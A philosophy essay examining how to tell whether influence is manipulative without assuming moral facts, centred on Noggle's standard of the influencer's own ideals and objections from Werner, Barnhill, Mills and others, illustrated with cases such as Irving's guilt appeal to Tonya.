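# How to judge whether influence is manipulative without assuming moral facts

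## What a judgement of manipulation needs, and what moral realism would supply

Manipulation is a way of influencing what another person believes, wants, feels or does. People usually contrast it with both rational persuasion and coercion, and they usually mean the word as a criticism. Many philosophers explain manipulation as moving someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from some ideal, such as truth or fit to the situation. On that explanation, judging an influence manipulative requires some view of what the ideal is. This is easy for a belief about the time of a train, but much harder for an emotion such as guilt, and harder still for anyone who doubts that there are moral facts independent of what people think and feel.

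Suppose that Tonya has saved up for a holiday. Irving thinks she should give the money to famine relief, and he describes starving children to her in vivid detail until she feels guilty and gives it. Everything he tells her is true. Afterwards Tonya complains that Irving manipulated her, because she had nothing to feel guilty about. Irving replies that a comfortable person ought to feel guilty while children starve, and that he only helped her to do so. They agree about the famine, the charity and what Irving said, but they disagree about whether Tonya ought to have felt guilty, and her complaint seems to depend on that.

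The case combines two from the literature. Irving, Tonya and the guilt trip come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), which lists making Tonya feel guilty as one of ten tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation. The entry adds that inducing guilt is perhaps not manipulative if what Tonya prefers to do is seriously immoral. The starving children come from *Manipulative Actions* (1996) by the philosopher Robert Noggle, who thought it plain that a sincere appeal of this sort does not manipulate anyone.

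### Two questions and several families of answers

Tonya claims both that Irving's influence was manipulative and that it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the identification question of how to tell which forms of influence are manipulative from the evaluation question of when and why manipulation is wrong.

How we define manipulation limits what we can say about when it is wrong. If manipulation were every influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, and if it were always wrong, then nobody could legitimately influence anybody except by argument, which few people would accept. Few philosophers settle both questions at once by defining manipulation as wrongful influence, much as murder is wrongful homicide. Allen Wood objects that moral argument goes better when a word like "manipulation" picks out objective facts about a situation, which can then serve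 as reasons for condemning it. The definition is also a problem for anyone who doubts that there are moral facts, because Irving and Tonya would have to settle whether he wronged her before they could settle whether he manipulated her, and that would return them to their original quarrel.

Separating the questions also leaves room for justified manipulation. In a harsher version of the example, Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb and Irving is an interrogator who plays on her feelings to find it. His tactics seem both manipulative and right. Some philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong *pro tanto*, which means there is always a moral reason against it, though weightier reasons can override it. Others hold that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which may lapse completely in a case like this. We can answer the identification question without choosing between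 these views. However, Jongepier and Klenk raise the possibility that manipulation is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. If so, the two questions may not be fully separable.

Answers to the identification question fall roughly into three families. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. This excludes too much if the bypassing must be complete, since none of Irving's ten tactics completely bypasses Tonya's deliberation. If any non-rational influence counts, the definition includes even dressing up for a job interview. The second family defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging, sulking, or a doctor letting a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The third defines it as trickery, which is like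 deception except that it can induce any faulty attitude, including an unfitting emotion, and not only a false belief. Trickery accounts explain Iago's manipulation well, but they have trouble with nagging, because a parent who gives in to a nagging teenager need not have acquired any faulty attitude. Some philosophers count influence as manipulative if it is either trickery or pressure. Noggle's more recent work links the two through the idea of a mistake, on the theory that pressure succeeds when the target gives in against her better judgement.

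Like trickery accounts, other accounts of manipulation need a standard. Philosophers who say that manipulation bypasses reason, but allow that some emotional appeals are rational, must say which appeals are rational. Those who say that it interferes with a person's response to reasons must also specify which reasons they mean. Pressure accounts need such a standard least, because an observer can establish that Irving threatened to sulk without deciding what Tonya ought to feel.

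Some philosophers deny that manipulation has a sharp definition. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) finds cases that the leading definitions wrongly include and others that they wrongly leave out, and comes to suspect that no definition will work. In the rest of the book he treats manipulation as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill takes a more practical approach, arguing that for many purposes it matters more to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable.

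One of Cohen's objections applies directly to Tonya's case. Noggle had written that it does not seem manipulative to make someone feel guilty about something clearly immoral. Cohen agrees that this is usually so, but says that a person can "rub in" a real transgression manipulatively, and that societies have norms about who may rebuke whom, over what and in what language. This is a good objection, because even if Tonya's guilt was entirely fitting, the way Irving produced it might not have been. A standard for attitudes determines which attitudes an influence ought to produce, but it covers how the influence produces them only if it includes ideals for how attitudes come about. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that such procedural ideals are necessary.

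### What realism would supply

Noggle described the manipulator as working three "levers", belief, desire and emotion, each of which has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the ones relevant to her situation. Desires should conform to her own beliefs about what she has most reason to do. Emotions should rest on true beliefs, suit the situation and make its important features stand out. Noggle conceded that reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, and he doubted that there is any objective standard for such things. Werner points out that people may dispute the general ideals, or accept them and dispute how they apply. Irving and Tonya could agree that guilt ought to suit the situation and still disagree about whether Tonya's does.

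Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* introduces it with a question adapted from Plato's *Euthyphro*: do people consider certain actions wrong because they are wrong, or are the actions wrong because people consider them wrong? Realists give the first answer. If they are right, and if the moral facts extend to what people ought to feel, then there is a correct level of guilt for Tonya, or at least a correct range, and either she or Irving is mistaken about it. Whatever Tonya thinks, influence leads her astray if it moves her away from that level, but not if it moves her toward it.

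This would give the word "astray" a fixed meaning, but it has drawbacks. Werner observes that on a purely objective standard, one person could manipulate another by moving her attitudes in a direction that both sincerely believe to be ideal, perhaps even after serious reflection. It would be odd to call that manipulation. Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, objects to realism more generally. She argues that even if it is a fact that deception is wrong, the realist has not explained why that fact has authority over anyone deciding what to do.

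### The alternatives to realism

Expressivists disagree with realists about what moral sentences mean. *Ethical Expressivism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out their view that "lying is wrong" expresses an attitude such as disapproval, and gets its meaning from that attitude, rather than describing lying. Expressing disapproval differs from reporting it. C. L. Stevenson, a founder of expressivism, noted that two people who merely reported their own feelings about torture would not be disagreeing about torture. He also thought that people make ethical claims more to influence one another than to inform one another. If Stevenson was right, "you ought to feel guilty" is part of Irving's campaign and not a neutral description of his aim. The best-known difficulty for expressivism comes from Peter Geach. Someone who says "if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother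 to lie is wrong" need not disapprove of lying, yet "lying is wrong" seems to mean the same there as it does alone.

Simon Blackburn developed quasi-realism, which starts from expressivism, and sought to justify talk of moral truth and error. Quasi-realists agree with realists on the *Euthyphro* question but reject their account of what a moral judgement is. To make sense of error, Blackburn relies on the idea that a person's moral sensibility, her settled way of responding to situations, could improve.

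Constructivists accept that there are truths about what people have reason to do, but think these truths depend on the standpoint of agents who value things. They disagree about how much that standpoint determines. Humean constructivists, such as Sharon Street, think a person's reasons depend on the values she happens to start with. The standard test case is an imagined Caligula whose attitudes are perfectly consistent and who values torturing people above everything else. Humean constructivists have to accept that he may have no reason at all to stop. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers consider this a serious problem for the view.

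Kantian constructivists hold that some moral requirements follow from the standpoint of any rational agent, even Caligula's. In Korsgaard's version, a person who values anything treats her own rational choice as able to confer value, so she must value that capacity in herself and, to be coherent, in everyone else. She calls her position "procedural realism", meaning that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) contrasts this with "substantive realism", on which the procedures are correct because they track truths that exist independently of them. Critics suspect that the Kantian argument reaches its conclusion only by relying on realist assumptions. If it succeeds, it might yield a single answer about Tonya's guilt that binds both her and Irving. A Humean would base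 the answer on Tonya's own values and would expect it to differ for someone with different values.

### Which ideals survive without moral facts

Much of Noggle's list does not depend on moral realism. Expressivism about ethics is a theory of ethical sentences only, and most of its defenders agree that "It is snowing" is true or false in the ordinary way. Whether Desdemona was unfaithful is the same kind of question, so on any view of ethics Iago gives Othello a false belief and a jealousy that rests on it. The same is true of the false belief in another of Noggle's cases, where a swindler poses as a police officer, persuades a woman to withdraw her life savings and runs off with them.

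The ideal for desires also works without assuming moral facts, because it compares what a person wants with her own opinion of what she has reason to do. When Satan tempts the fasting Christ to turn stones into bread, he tries to set a desire against Christ's own judgement. An observer can see the conflict without knowing whether fasting is good.

"Beliefs ought to be true" is a norm, but not a moral one. A person can doubt that moral facts exist and still accept that a false belief falls short of a standard. Philosophers who reject all independent norms, not only moral ones, do need to explain this norm further.

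Relevance can be judged without moral realism in some cases but not others. Noggle describes a couple, Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing where to eat. When Hansel sulks on Gretel's turn, he is trying to give his preference more weight than their agreement allows. No such agreement fixes how much a stranger's hunger should count against Tonya's holiday. Irving told her nothing false, and by the end she wanted to do what she believed she had most reason to do. Their dispute is entirely about moral weight and emotional fit, which realism was supposed to settle and the surviving ideals do not.

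### Five tests for a replacement

A standard for that area has to come from somewhere else. The main candidates are the influencer's own ideals, what follows from the target's values on reflection, the attitudes of an improved moral sensibility, and the requirements of rational agency. A satisfactory standard should pass five tests.

1. It fits the clear cases. Iago and the bank swindler should come out as manipulators, and the well-dressed job applicant should not. If Cohen is right that the concept has no sharp edge, a doubtful verdict on a borderline case counts for little.
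2. The influencer can apply it. Noggle argued that it makes little sense to prohibit manipulation if people cannot tell when they are doing it.
3. The target or an observer can apply it. Blame, justification and excuse are practices that people share, and Werner warns that they become precarious when each influencer is the only authority on what she did.
4. It helps to explain the wrong. Philosophers have pointed to harm, to lost autonomy and to treating a person as a device. Harm cannot be the whole explanation, because people also object to manipulation that benefits its target. Sophie Gibert holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, and if so, no standard of attitudes will explain it.
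5. It assumes no moral facts. It may draw on ordinary facts, including facts about what people value, and it may reach moral conclusions from them. It may not start from the premise that Tonya's guilt was, or was not, what morality required. Realists can use a standard that passes this test as well as anyone else can.

The second and third tests are hard to pass together, since an influencer knows her own intentions better than her target's values, and the target knows those values better than the influencer's intentions. The fourth and fifth are also hard to pass together, because an explanation of the wrong that starts from no moral fact has to start from something people care about, and it may have no force for someone who does not care about that thing. The realist's own standard fails the fifth test by design. It also does poorly on the second and third, because even if there is a fact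 about how guilty Tonya should have felt, she and Irving have no agreed way of finding it.

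## Testing influence by the influencer's own ideals

Irving and Tonya cannot agree on how guilty she ought to feel, but an observer can still ask what Irving himself thought. If he believed that her guilt fitted her situation, he was trying to bring her closer to what he considered right. If he thought the holiday perfectly reasonable and made her feel guilty anyway, because he earns a commission on donations, he was leading her away from what he considered right. To tell these cases apart, the observer needs to know Irving's opinions, which are ordinary psychological facts, but not whether they are correct. Noggle proposed a standard of this kind in 1996, and much of the later literature either builds on it or disputes it.

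### Noggle's definition

Noggle examined eight cases, including lies, insinuation, temptation, sulking and conditioning, and concluded that each is an attempt to move one of the three levers away from its ideal setting. More precisely, he added, a manipulator tries to move the lever further from the ideal than it already is, since few people have ideal beliefs, desires or emotions.

Noggle's ideal for belief is that a person attends to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the situation. The "only if" rules out red herrings like Iago's. Iago drops hints, seldom needing to lie outright, and gets Othello to treat as evidence a misplaced handkerchief that Othello would normally have ignored. Leaving relevant things unsaid violates the "if", as when charity collectors keep quiet about how much of the money pays for salaries.

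Othello's jealousy is unfitting because it rests on a false belief, but an emotion can also be unfitting when the person has all the facts. In another of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Paul dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry about the cancellation, which calls only for some sadness. Hansel's sulk over dinner is similar, since it tells Gretel nothing new and works only on her sympathy.

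Noggle's example for desire is a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. If they really conditioned him, they gave him a desire to move without giving him any belief that he had a reason to.

In all these cases Noggle was defining an attempt. Paul acts manipulatively even if Peter stays calm.

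### Whose ideals count

Noggle saw three ways to specify the ideals. They could be objective, which he thought unpromising. They could be the target's, so that influence would be manipulative if it moved her away from what she considered ideal for herself. Or they could be the influencer's ideals for the target, which was Noggle's choice. These may differ from the influencer's ideals for himself. For example, a surgeon may think that she herself ought to be calm but that a patient who ignores a tumour ought to be a little afraid.

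Choosing the influencer's ideals does not imply that they are correct, or that no ideals are. Werner describes the subjectivism involved as merely methodological.

Noggle's first reason for this choice was a parallel with lying. A person lies when she asserts something she does not believe in order to make someone else believe it, even if it is true. Noggle regarded lying as one form of manipulation, so he thought manipulating beliefs must also depend on what the influencer believes. Otherwise someone could manipulate a friend by telling her what he believed was true and relevant, or could tell her a cunning lie without manipulating her. He then extended the rule to desires and emotions for symmetry.

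The parallel between manipulation and lying explains some verdicts well. Suppose Desdemona had been unfaithful without Iago knowing it. Othello's belief in her infidelity would have been true, but Iago would still have been trying to deceive him, and few people would stop calling Iago manipulative. Conversely, someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying, and Noggle likewise held that an advertiser who sincerely believes in his advertisement is not being manipulative.

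Jason Hanna, who prefers an objective standard, would give up the idea that lying and manipulation belong to the same family. Werner points out that even those who keep the idea could hold that a lie must be false as well as disbelieved by the speaker, as some theories of lying do. He adds that a liar contradicts her own beliefs, while a manipulator acts against her ideals for someone else's mind, which are harder to identify.

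The step from beliefs to emotions is the weakest part of Noggle's argument. A liar and her victim normally accept the same standard, truth, and the lie works because the victim relies on that standard. Irving and Tonya share no standard for guilt, so Tonya has much less reason to judge what he did to her by his opinion.

Noggle's second reason is that people should be able to tell when they are manipulating someone. His standard makes this possible because an influencer can at least be sure of what she thinks. The requirement is sensible, but people do accept some norms that they can break without noticing. They forbid carelessness, for example, even though careless people often don't know they are being careless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk even defines manipulation as a kind of negligence in which the manipulator disregards whether his method reveals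 reasons to the target.

Noggle rejected the target's ideals as the standard because influencers cannot easily know them. Kate Manne objects that his own choice only moves the ignorance to targets and observers, who cannot know whether manipulation has occurred. Noggle had conceded much of this in 1996, when he concluded that it is better to encourage people to feel guilty about their own manipulative acts than to set up a system of blame. He also noted that people know the motives of friends and family best, yet these are often the people it is least appropriate to blame.

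In 2018 he suggested using the influencer's ideals to settle whether an individual was guilty of acting manipulatively. Objective ideals might then settle policy questions, such as whether health workers may use "nudges" (small changes in how they present a choice). Werner replies that nothing would then connect the two uses of "manipulative". Also, anyone who doubts that there are objective standards for emotions can't use the policy half of the proposal in exactly those cases where people disagree about emotions.

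Werner goes further and argues that the standard may not guide even the influencer. Suppose Irving wants to avoid manipulating Tonya and asks himself what would be ideal for her. He could imagine himself in her position with all his own values, but her needs and commitments may differ from his, so the answer might have little to do with her. He could instead imagine having all of her values too, but then he would be applying her ideals and not his own. Noggle does not say which of the many compromises between the two is right. This is a serious difficulty for a conscientious person in a hard case, but not for Iago, who knows that his evidence is worthless.

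### The test in steps

To show how much an observer would have to know, Noggle imagined that Smith makes Jones very angry about something. Whether Smith acts manipulatively depends on how angry he thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and how he expects his actions to change Jones's anger. Noggle gave no figures, but an invented scale from 0 to 10 makes the comparison easier to follow.

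1. Find the level of anger that Smith thinks fits Jones's situation. Say that it is 3.
2. Find the level that Smith thinks Jones has now. Say that it is 2, which leaves a gap of 1.
3. Find the level that Smith is trying to produce. Say that it is 7, which would leave a gap of 4.
4. Compare the gaps. Smith is trying to widen the gap from 1 to 4, so he is acting manipulatively.

Now suppose that Smith thinks 7 fits, perhaps because he believes that Jones was robbed by his business partner. Smith is trying to reduce the gap from 5 to 0, so he is not acting manipulatively. He might use the same words in both cases, with the same effect. The calculation does not include Jones's actual level of anger or Jones's opinion of how angry he should be.

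The numbers are invented to show direction and do not measure anger, so they cannot settle cases where the direction is unclear. Suppose Smith thinks Jones's anger should be at 5, believes it is at 1, and tries to raise it to 8. The gap between Jones's anger and Smith's ideal would shrink from 4 to 3, but Smith would be deliberately making Jones angrier than he thinks Jones should be, which looks manipulative. Noggle does not explain how to compare too much anger with too little.

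Noggle compares the attitude Smith aims for with the one Jones already has, whereas Werner's restatement compares it with the one Jones would otherwise have had. Suppose Smith thinks anger at level 3 is fitting, and Jones is at 7 but would soon calm down to 3 if Smith did not keep reminding him of the insult. On Noggle's wording, Smith does nothing manipulative, because the gap between Jones's anger and Smith's ideal stays at 4. On Werner's wording, Smith is manipulative, because he keeps open a gap that would have closed. Werner's version is better here, because keeping someone angry can be just as manipulative as making him angry.

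Noggle also considered people who temporarily lead someone astray to bring them to a better state later. If Smith can eventually get Jones from 2 to 3 only by first raising him to 7, raising him to 7 is still manipulative. Noggle thought this might sometimes be permissible, depending on how important the final state is and how bad the intermediate one is.

### Why an emotional appeal can pass

The same comparison explains why Noggle did not count a vivid description of famine as manipulation. The speaker wants his listener to be sad enough to give the starving children the weight he thinks they deserve. He appeals to feeling, but he is moving her toward what he thinks is ideal. Noggle called this "non-rational counselling".

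On this view, no method is manipulative in itself. Conditioning can be brainwashing, but it is therapy if a psychologist uses it to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs about what she has reason to do. Telling someone a true and interesting fact can also be either kind or manipulative. In Noggle's example, two people at a dinner are competing for the affection of a third. One of them mentions a new finding in chemistry because she knows that her rival, a chemist, will ruminate on it all evening and annoy the person they both want to impress. The chemist may be grateful for the news, but his rival has still acted manipulatively, because she meant to distract him from what she thought mattered at the dinner.

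This is an advantage over theories that treat every appeal to emotion as suspect, since much ordinary moral persuasion works by getting people to imagine how someone else feels. However, it makes Irving's innocence depend entirely on his sincerity. He manipulates Tonya if he tries to make her miserable while thinking she should feel only mildly uneasy, but not if he thinks she should be miserable. By the same reasoning, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears does not manipulate anyone, a result that Noggle accepted. He stressed that people can behave badly without manipulating. Tonya might reasonably accuse Irving of being pushy or cruel, or of not respecting her right to reject his advice.

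### Barnhill's amendments

Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, the draft of a chapter she published in 2014, calls Noggle's account substantially correct but too broad. She works mostly with pairs of similar cases. In one pair, a homeowner bakes cookies before an open house so that the smell will make visitors more likely to offer, and a bakery worker puts fresh cookies in an open window so that the smell will draw in passers-by. Barnhill considers only the homeowner manipulative, because the smell of a house on the day of a visit is a poor motive for buying it, while the smell of cookies is an acceptable motive for buying cookies.

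The pair supports Noggle's claim that direction matters more than method. But the verdict on the homeowner depends on whether she herself thinks the smell is a poor motive. Barnhill doesn't need to say that she does, because almost everyone would. In a less obvious case, a father who thinks his daughter's trip to Brazil costs too much makes her feel guilty by repeating that her parents will be sick with fear. Here Barnhill has to stipulate that the father considers that much guilt unwarranted.

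Barnhill's first substantial amendment is that manipulation must influence beliefs, desires or emotions directly. If the father secretly gave his daughter ecstasy, so that she became agreeable and cancelled the trip, he would make her fall short of his ideals, but Barnhill would not call it manipulation. She admits that "directly" is imprecise, since it has to exclude the drug but include the cookies. She also excludes lying and intimidation, and concedes that readers may find this ad hoc. If she is right that lying is not a form of manipulation, Noggle's first argument starts from a false assumption.

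Barnhill's second amendment concerns self-interest. In an invented scene, the political adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and Bush approves torture and invades Iraq for that reason. Barnhill sees this as advice, not manipulation, even if Rove thinks a president should not be so self-interested. But manipulation can also benefit its target, as when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. Barnhill therefore requires that the target fall short of the manipulator's ideals "in ways typically not in her self-interest", or in ways likely not to be in her interest in the present context. The nurse's case meets this requirement because flirtation is typically a bad guide to medical decisions, even though it helps this patient.

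Tonya's case shows what the amendment changes. Suppose a friend privately agrees with Irving that she should give the money away, but he wants company on the holiday, so he plays up her longing for the sea until she stops thinking about the famine. He manipulates her by Noggle's definition but probably not by Barnhill's, because caring more about one's own pleasures is typically in one's interest. Many people would agree with Noggle.

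The amendment also requires someone to say what Tonya's interests are. If they are her health, her money and what she wants, an observer can identify them without assuming moral facts. If they include being a decent person, the disagreement with Irving returns. Barnhill's published definition refers to ideals without saying that they are the manipulator's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she considers ordinary usage inconsistent about whose ideals count.

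### Mills on bad reasons

Claudia Mills gave a similar account in 1995, based on reasons. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) quotes her view that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", while knowing that they are bad. The manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and a bad reason may work better than a good one. On Mills's account, Irving would manipulate Tonya by telling her that all her colleagues had donated if he thought this irrelevant to whether she should, but not if he thought it relevant, however weak the reason seemed to anyone else.

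Mills and Noggle thus both make the influencer's opinion decisive. They differ about cases in which nobody offers a reason. Noggle objected that some manipulators of desire and emotion do not try to persuade anyone of anything. Barnhill makes the same objection with the homeowner's cookies, which are not a bad reason disguised as a good one. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Mills later widened her account to match Noggle's. Noggle now sees the difference as small, because getting someone to act on an unfitting emotion is much like getting her to act on a bad reason.

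The political theorist Keith Dowding asks for more than sincerity about what is ideal for the target. His conditions for honest persuasion require, among other things, that the speaker give the reasons that convinced him and arouse only emotions that he feels himself, for the same cause. A politician breaks the condition on emotion if he makes voters fear immigrants as criminals when he actually fears that they will become citizens and vote for the other party. Dowding also expects the speaker to be willing to change his mind if the other side has the better argument. He presents these conditions as sufficient for persuasion not to be manipulative, so breaking one does not prove manipulation. If Irving calmly made Tonya feel a guilt he had never felt, he would break the condition on emotion, but he could still pass Noggle's test if he thought the guilt was right for her.

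All these accounts are easiest to apply to a single influencer. Noggle points out that dozens of people may work on one campaign advertisement and may disagree about which of its reasons are good. He asks whether to go by the opinion of the majority, the person who made the final decision or the person who delivers the message, but doesn't settle the question.

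## Sincere racists and egoists: where the influencer's ideals give doubtful verdicts

On Noggle's standard, people manipulate someone only if they try to move her away from what they think ideal for her. A racist who believes his neighbours ought to fear another race, and tries to make them afraid, is therefore not manipulating them. Noggle accepted this result. He pointed out that manipulation is one vice among several, and that we can still condemn the racist for his racism. He thought some beliefs are so pernicious that merely holding them can be highly immoral, so a sincere racist might even be worse than someone who stirs up the same fears without sharing them.

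He also had a practical reason for keeping the vices apart. Racism calls for refutation and education, while selfishness calls for attempts to awaken sympathy. Refuting a cynic who already knows that the fears are groundless would waste time.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry that Noggle lets racists off lightly, but it is less satisfactory from the point of view of the people they frighten. Noggle deliberately defined what it is to act manipulatively, not what it is to be manipulated. A woman who comes to fear a harmless family next door has the same false beliefs and fear whether or not the man who frightened her was sincere. She might well say afterwards that he manipulated her, but on Noggle's view she would have to find out what he believed before she could know that.

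### The racist principal

Werner thinks it matters whom the racist is addressing. A racist who frightens people he regards as his own may care about them in a misguided way. But Werner imagines a school principal talking to a student whose group has suffered generations of oppression and whom he considers inferior. The principal is elaborately condescending because he wants to make her less secure and give her what he regards as a healthy fear of his own group's power. He sincerely believes this fear is ideal for her because it reminds her of her place.

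A defender of Noggle might look for an ideal that the principal is violating. If the principal thinks that fear should rest on good reasons, and would admit that a condescending voice is not one, then he does manipulate the student. But he may have no opinion about reasons for fear, or may think that this standard does not apply to her. He may even regard his arrogance as a sign of his group's superiority, and so as an excellent reason for her to be afraid.

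Werner expects mixed reactions to this case, so he adds that the principal also wants to stop the student from thinking clearly. Jason Hanna regards a very similar act, using a tone of voice to deter a person from thinking for herself, as a paradigm of manipulation. But if the principal believes that unthinking obedience is ideal for this student, he is still not a manipulator by Noggle's standard.

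Noggle could avoid this result by insisting on his general ideals. He held that people should attend to what is true and relevant. If that applies to the student regardless of what the principal thinks, anyone who stops her from thinking leads her astray. The influencer's opinion would determine only how the general ideals apply to a particular person. This compromise is sensible and assumes no moral facts, because truth and relevance are not moral ideals. However, the principal could still decide which emotions suit the student's situation.

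### Egon and Maria

Werner's next character, Egon, values only the satisfaction of his own desires. He is sure that other people's beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal when they serve him best. He argues with people, threatens them, deceives them or plays on their feelings, depending on what works. When he uses people this way, he never leads them away from what he considers ideal, so Noggle's standard implies that he can never manipulate anyone for his own benefit.

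Noggle accepted a milder version of this result. Some people who sulk, especially children, honestly believe they deserve more attention than they get. He thought that accusing them of manipulation makes no more sense than accusing someone of lying when she says something false that she believes. But he also described manipulators as treating their victims like objects or machines, which, as Werner points out, is how Egon treats people.

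Egon's lies raise another problem, which Werner does not discuss. Suppose Egon knows that a meeting is going ahead but tells a colleague that their boss has cancelled it, so that he can go alone and take credit for her work. He is lying, but he thinks it ideal for her to believe it is cancelled, so he is not moving her away from his ideal for her. This breaks the parallel between lying and manipulation that was Noggle's first argument for using the influencer's ideals. To restore it, Noggle would have to treat truth as an ideal for the colleague's beliefs even though Egon does not.

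Werner contrasts Egon with Maria, an extreme narcissist in Barnhill's published chapter, who has no opinion about what is ideal for other people. An observer can compare what Egon is trying to produce with what he thinks ideal, even if the verdict is surprising. No such comparison is possible for Maria, because she has no view about how much anger or guilt is right for anyone else. If manipulating people requires intending to lead them astray, Maria cannot manipulate anyone, and the same would seem to hold for an AI system that had no views about its users.

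One of Werner's reviewers noted that psychologists routinely describe people like Egon as manipulative. Psychologists group narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy together as the "dark triad". Werner argues that Egon, though extreme, is relevant to ordinary life because he is at the far end of a spectrum. Most people's ideas of what is good for others are somewhat biased toward their own convenience.

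Irving manipulated Tonya when he made her feel guilty about her holiday to earn a commission, because he thought the holiday was perfectly reasonable. Suppose that after a year of earning commissions he has talked himself into believing that comfortable people ought to feel dreadful about famine, a belief he would never have formed without the money. He gives Tonya the same speech and she feels the same guilt, but by Noggle's definition he no longer manipulates her, because he is now sincere. Werner's general complaint is that selfish influence is less likely to count as manipulation the more self-centred or careless the influencer's ideas about others are, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

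One could defend Noggle by saying that Egon lacks a guilty mind, since he does not think he is leading anyone astray. Werner replies that people have some responsibility to overcome their own biases, and that failing to try may be part of what makes them manipulative. Werner's other reply is that manipulation may not require a guilty mind at all, as Hanna argues. Even if it does, an account could add other requirements, whereas Noggle treats awareness of leading someone astray as sufficient.

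### When Egon is kind

Werner considers his last group of cases the strongest evidence against Noggle. Egon sometimes fails to live up to his values because he feels too weak to deceive people, follows social norms he does not really accept, or feels empathy he cannot suppress. He then treats people honestly and kindly, painfully aware that this does not serve him. Since he thinks people are in their ideal condition only when they serve him, he believes he is leading them astray. The racist principal might similarly slip into professional habits and give the student useful information and encouragement, while still believing she would be better off uneducated. On Noggle's standard, both men manipulate people when they treat them decently.

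For Noggle, manipulation is an attempt to lead someone astray, so a principal acting from habit may not be manipulating the student. But suppose that he feels a moment of pity and deliberately encourages her, knowing that he is making her more confident than he thinks she ought to be. He does not aim to make her confidence unfitting, but manipulators rarely have such an aim. Paul made Peter angry about the picnic because he wanted Peter to dislike Mary, not because he wanted the anger to be unfitting. If Paul manipulates Peter by knowingly producing an emotion that he thinks unfitting, then the principal also manipulates the student when he encourages her out of pity.

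Barnhill's amendment helps with the principal's case by excluding influence of a kind that usually serves the target's interests. Education and confidence are usually good for students, so on her account the principal is not manipulative when he departs from his ideals and treats students decently. An observer can work this out from ordinary facts about what the student wants and needs. However, the amendment adds a condition to Noggle's definition, so it can only narrow the definition and cannot make Egon count as a manipulator when he is being selfish.

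### Whose ideals for whom

Werner traces these difficulties to an ambiguity in the phrase "ideal for the target". The influencer must accept the ideals himself, which Werner calls the endorsement requirement. The ideals must also be about what is good for the target, so the influencer must to some extent put himself in her place. Werner calls this the identification requirement. The two requirements conflict when Irving wonders whether to imagine Tonya's situation with his own values or with hers. If he relied entirely on hers, he would be applying a standard based on the target's ideals. Werner suspects that this is why Alexander Fischer and Christian Illies read Noggle as proposing such a standard.

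Observers face this ambiguity too. The principal's beliefs about what is good for his student seem to have more to do with his own longing for power than with her. Werner compares them to a supposed biography of David Hume that contains nothing about Hume's life but closely matches Aretha Franklin's. It would be odd to accept that the book is about Hume just because of its title. Werner concludes that we cannot tell whether a belief is about what is good for someone without judging whether it is at least plausible. Noggle's account rules out that judgement because it uses the influencer's ideals whether or not they are correct.

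Werner may be overstating this. A biography can be wrong on every page and still be about Hume, if the author worked from records of Hume's life and would have written something different had the records been different. An observer could similarly ask whether an influencer's view of what is ideal for a person would change if her needs, circumstances or commitments changed. Egon's view would change only with his own convenience, so we can deny that he has any real ideals for other people without knowing what is ideal for them. The principal is a harder case. His view depends on the group the student belongs to but on very little else about her, and it isn't clear how much else it would have to depend on to count as a real ideal for her.

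Werner sketches what a sound identification requirement would include. The influencer would consider how the target's situation and interests differ from his own, and how each of them interprets those differences. He would recognise that people disagree about ideal attitudes. He would bear in mind the limits of his own knowledge and his vulnerabilities, as well as hers. He would be willing to discuss her reasons openly to reach mutual understanding. He would also respect forms of self-expression and commitment that are not based on reasons, including existential choices.

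Irving would therefore have to find out what the holiday means to Tonya, concede that people differ about how guilty comfortable people should feel, and listen to her reasons for going. He would also have to accept that she may simply want very much to go. He could do all this and still tell her that she ought to feel guilty. The procedure requires no moral fact about the correct amount of guilt, and Tonya could judge much of it herself, since she knows whether he asked and listened. But it relies on values that the principal and Egon reject, such as openness to the other person's reasons. It is also more a description of how to treat someone than a way of identifying ideal attitudes. Werner himself suggests that it may be simpler to state norms for the interaction directly, as Michael Klenk does when he defines manipulation as a kind of negligence.

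### Motives that influencers hide from themselves

In the cases so far, the influencer's aim has been clear. It is less clear in Kate Manne's example of Joan, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Joan lavishes expensive gifts on relatives who she feels have neglected her. The gifts look like a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan does not seem to be consciously trying to do that. Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

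Noggle could accommodate Joan by counting unconscious intentions. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a workshop paper on well-meant manipulation, similarly assumes that manipulative behaviour must be intentional, but not that the person must be fully aware of what she intends. Counting unconscious intentions would conflict with Noggle's aim that influencers be able to tell when they are manipulating someone, because Joan can't. His advice that people look into their own hearts would not help her much either.

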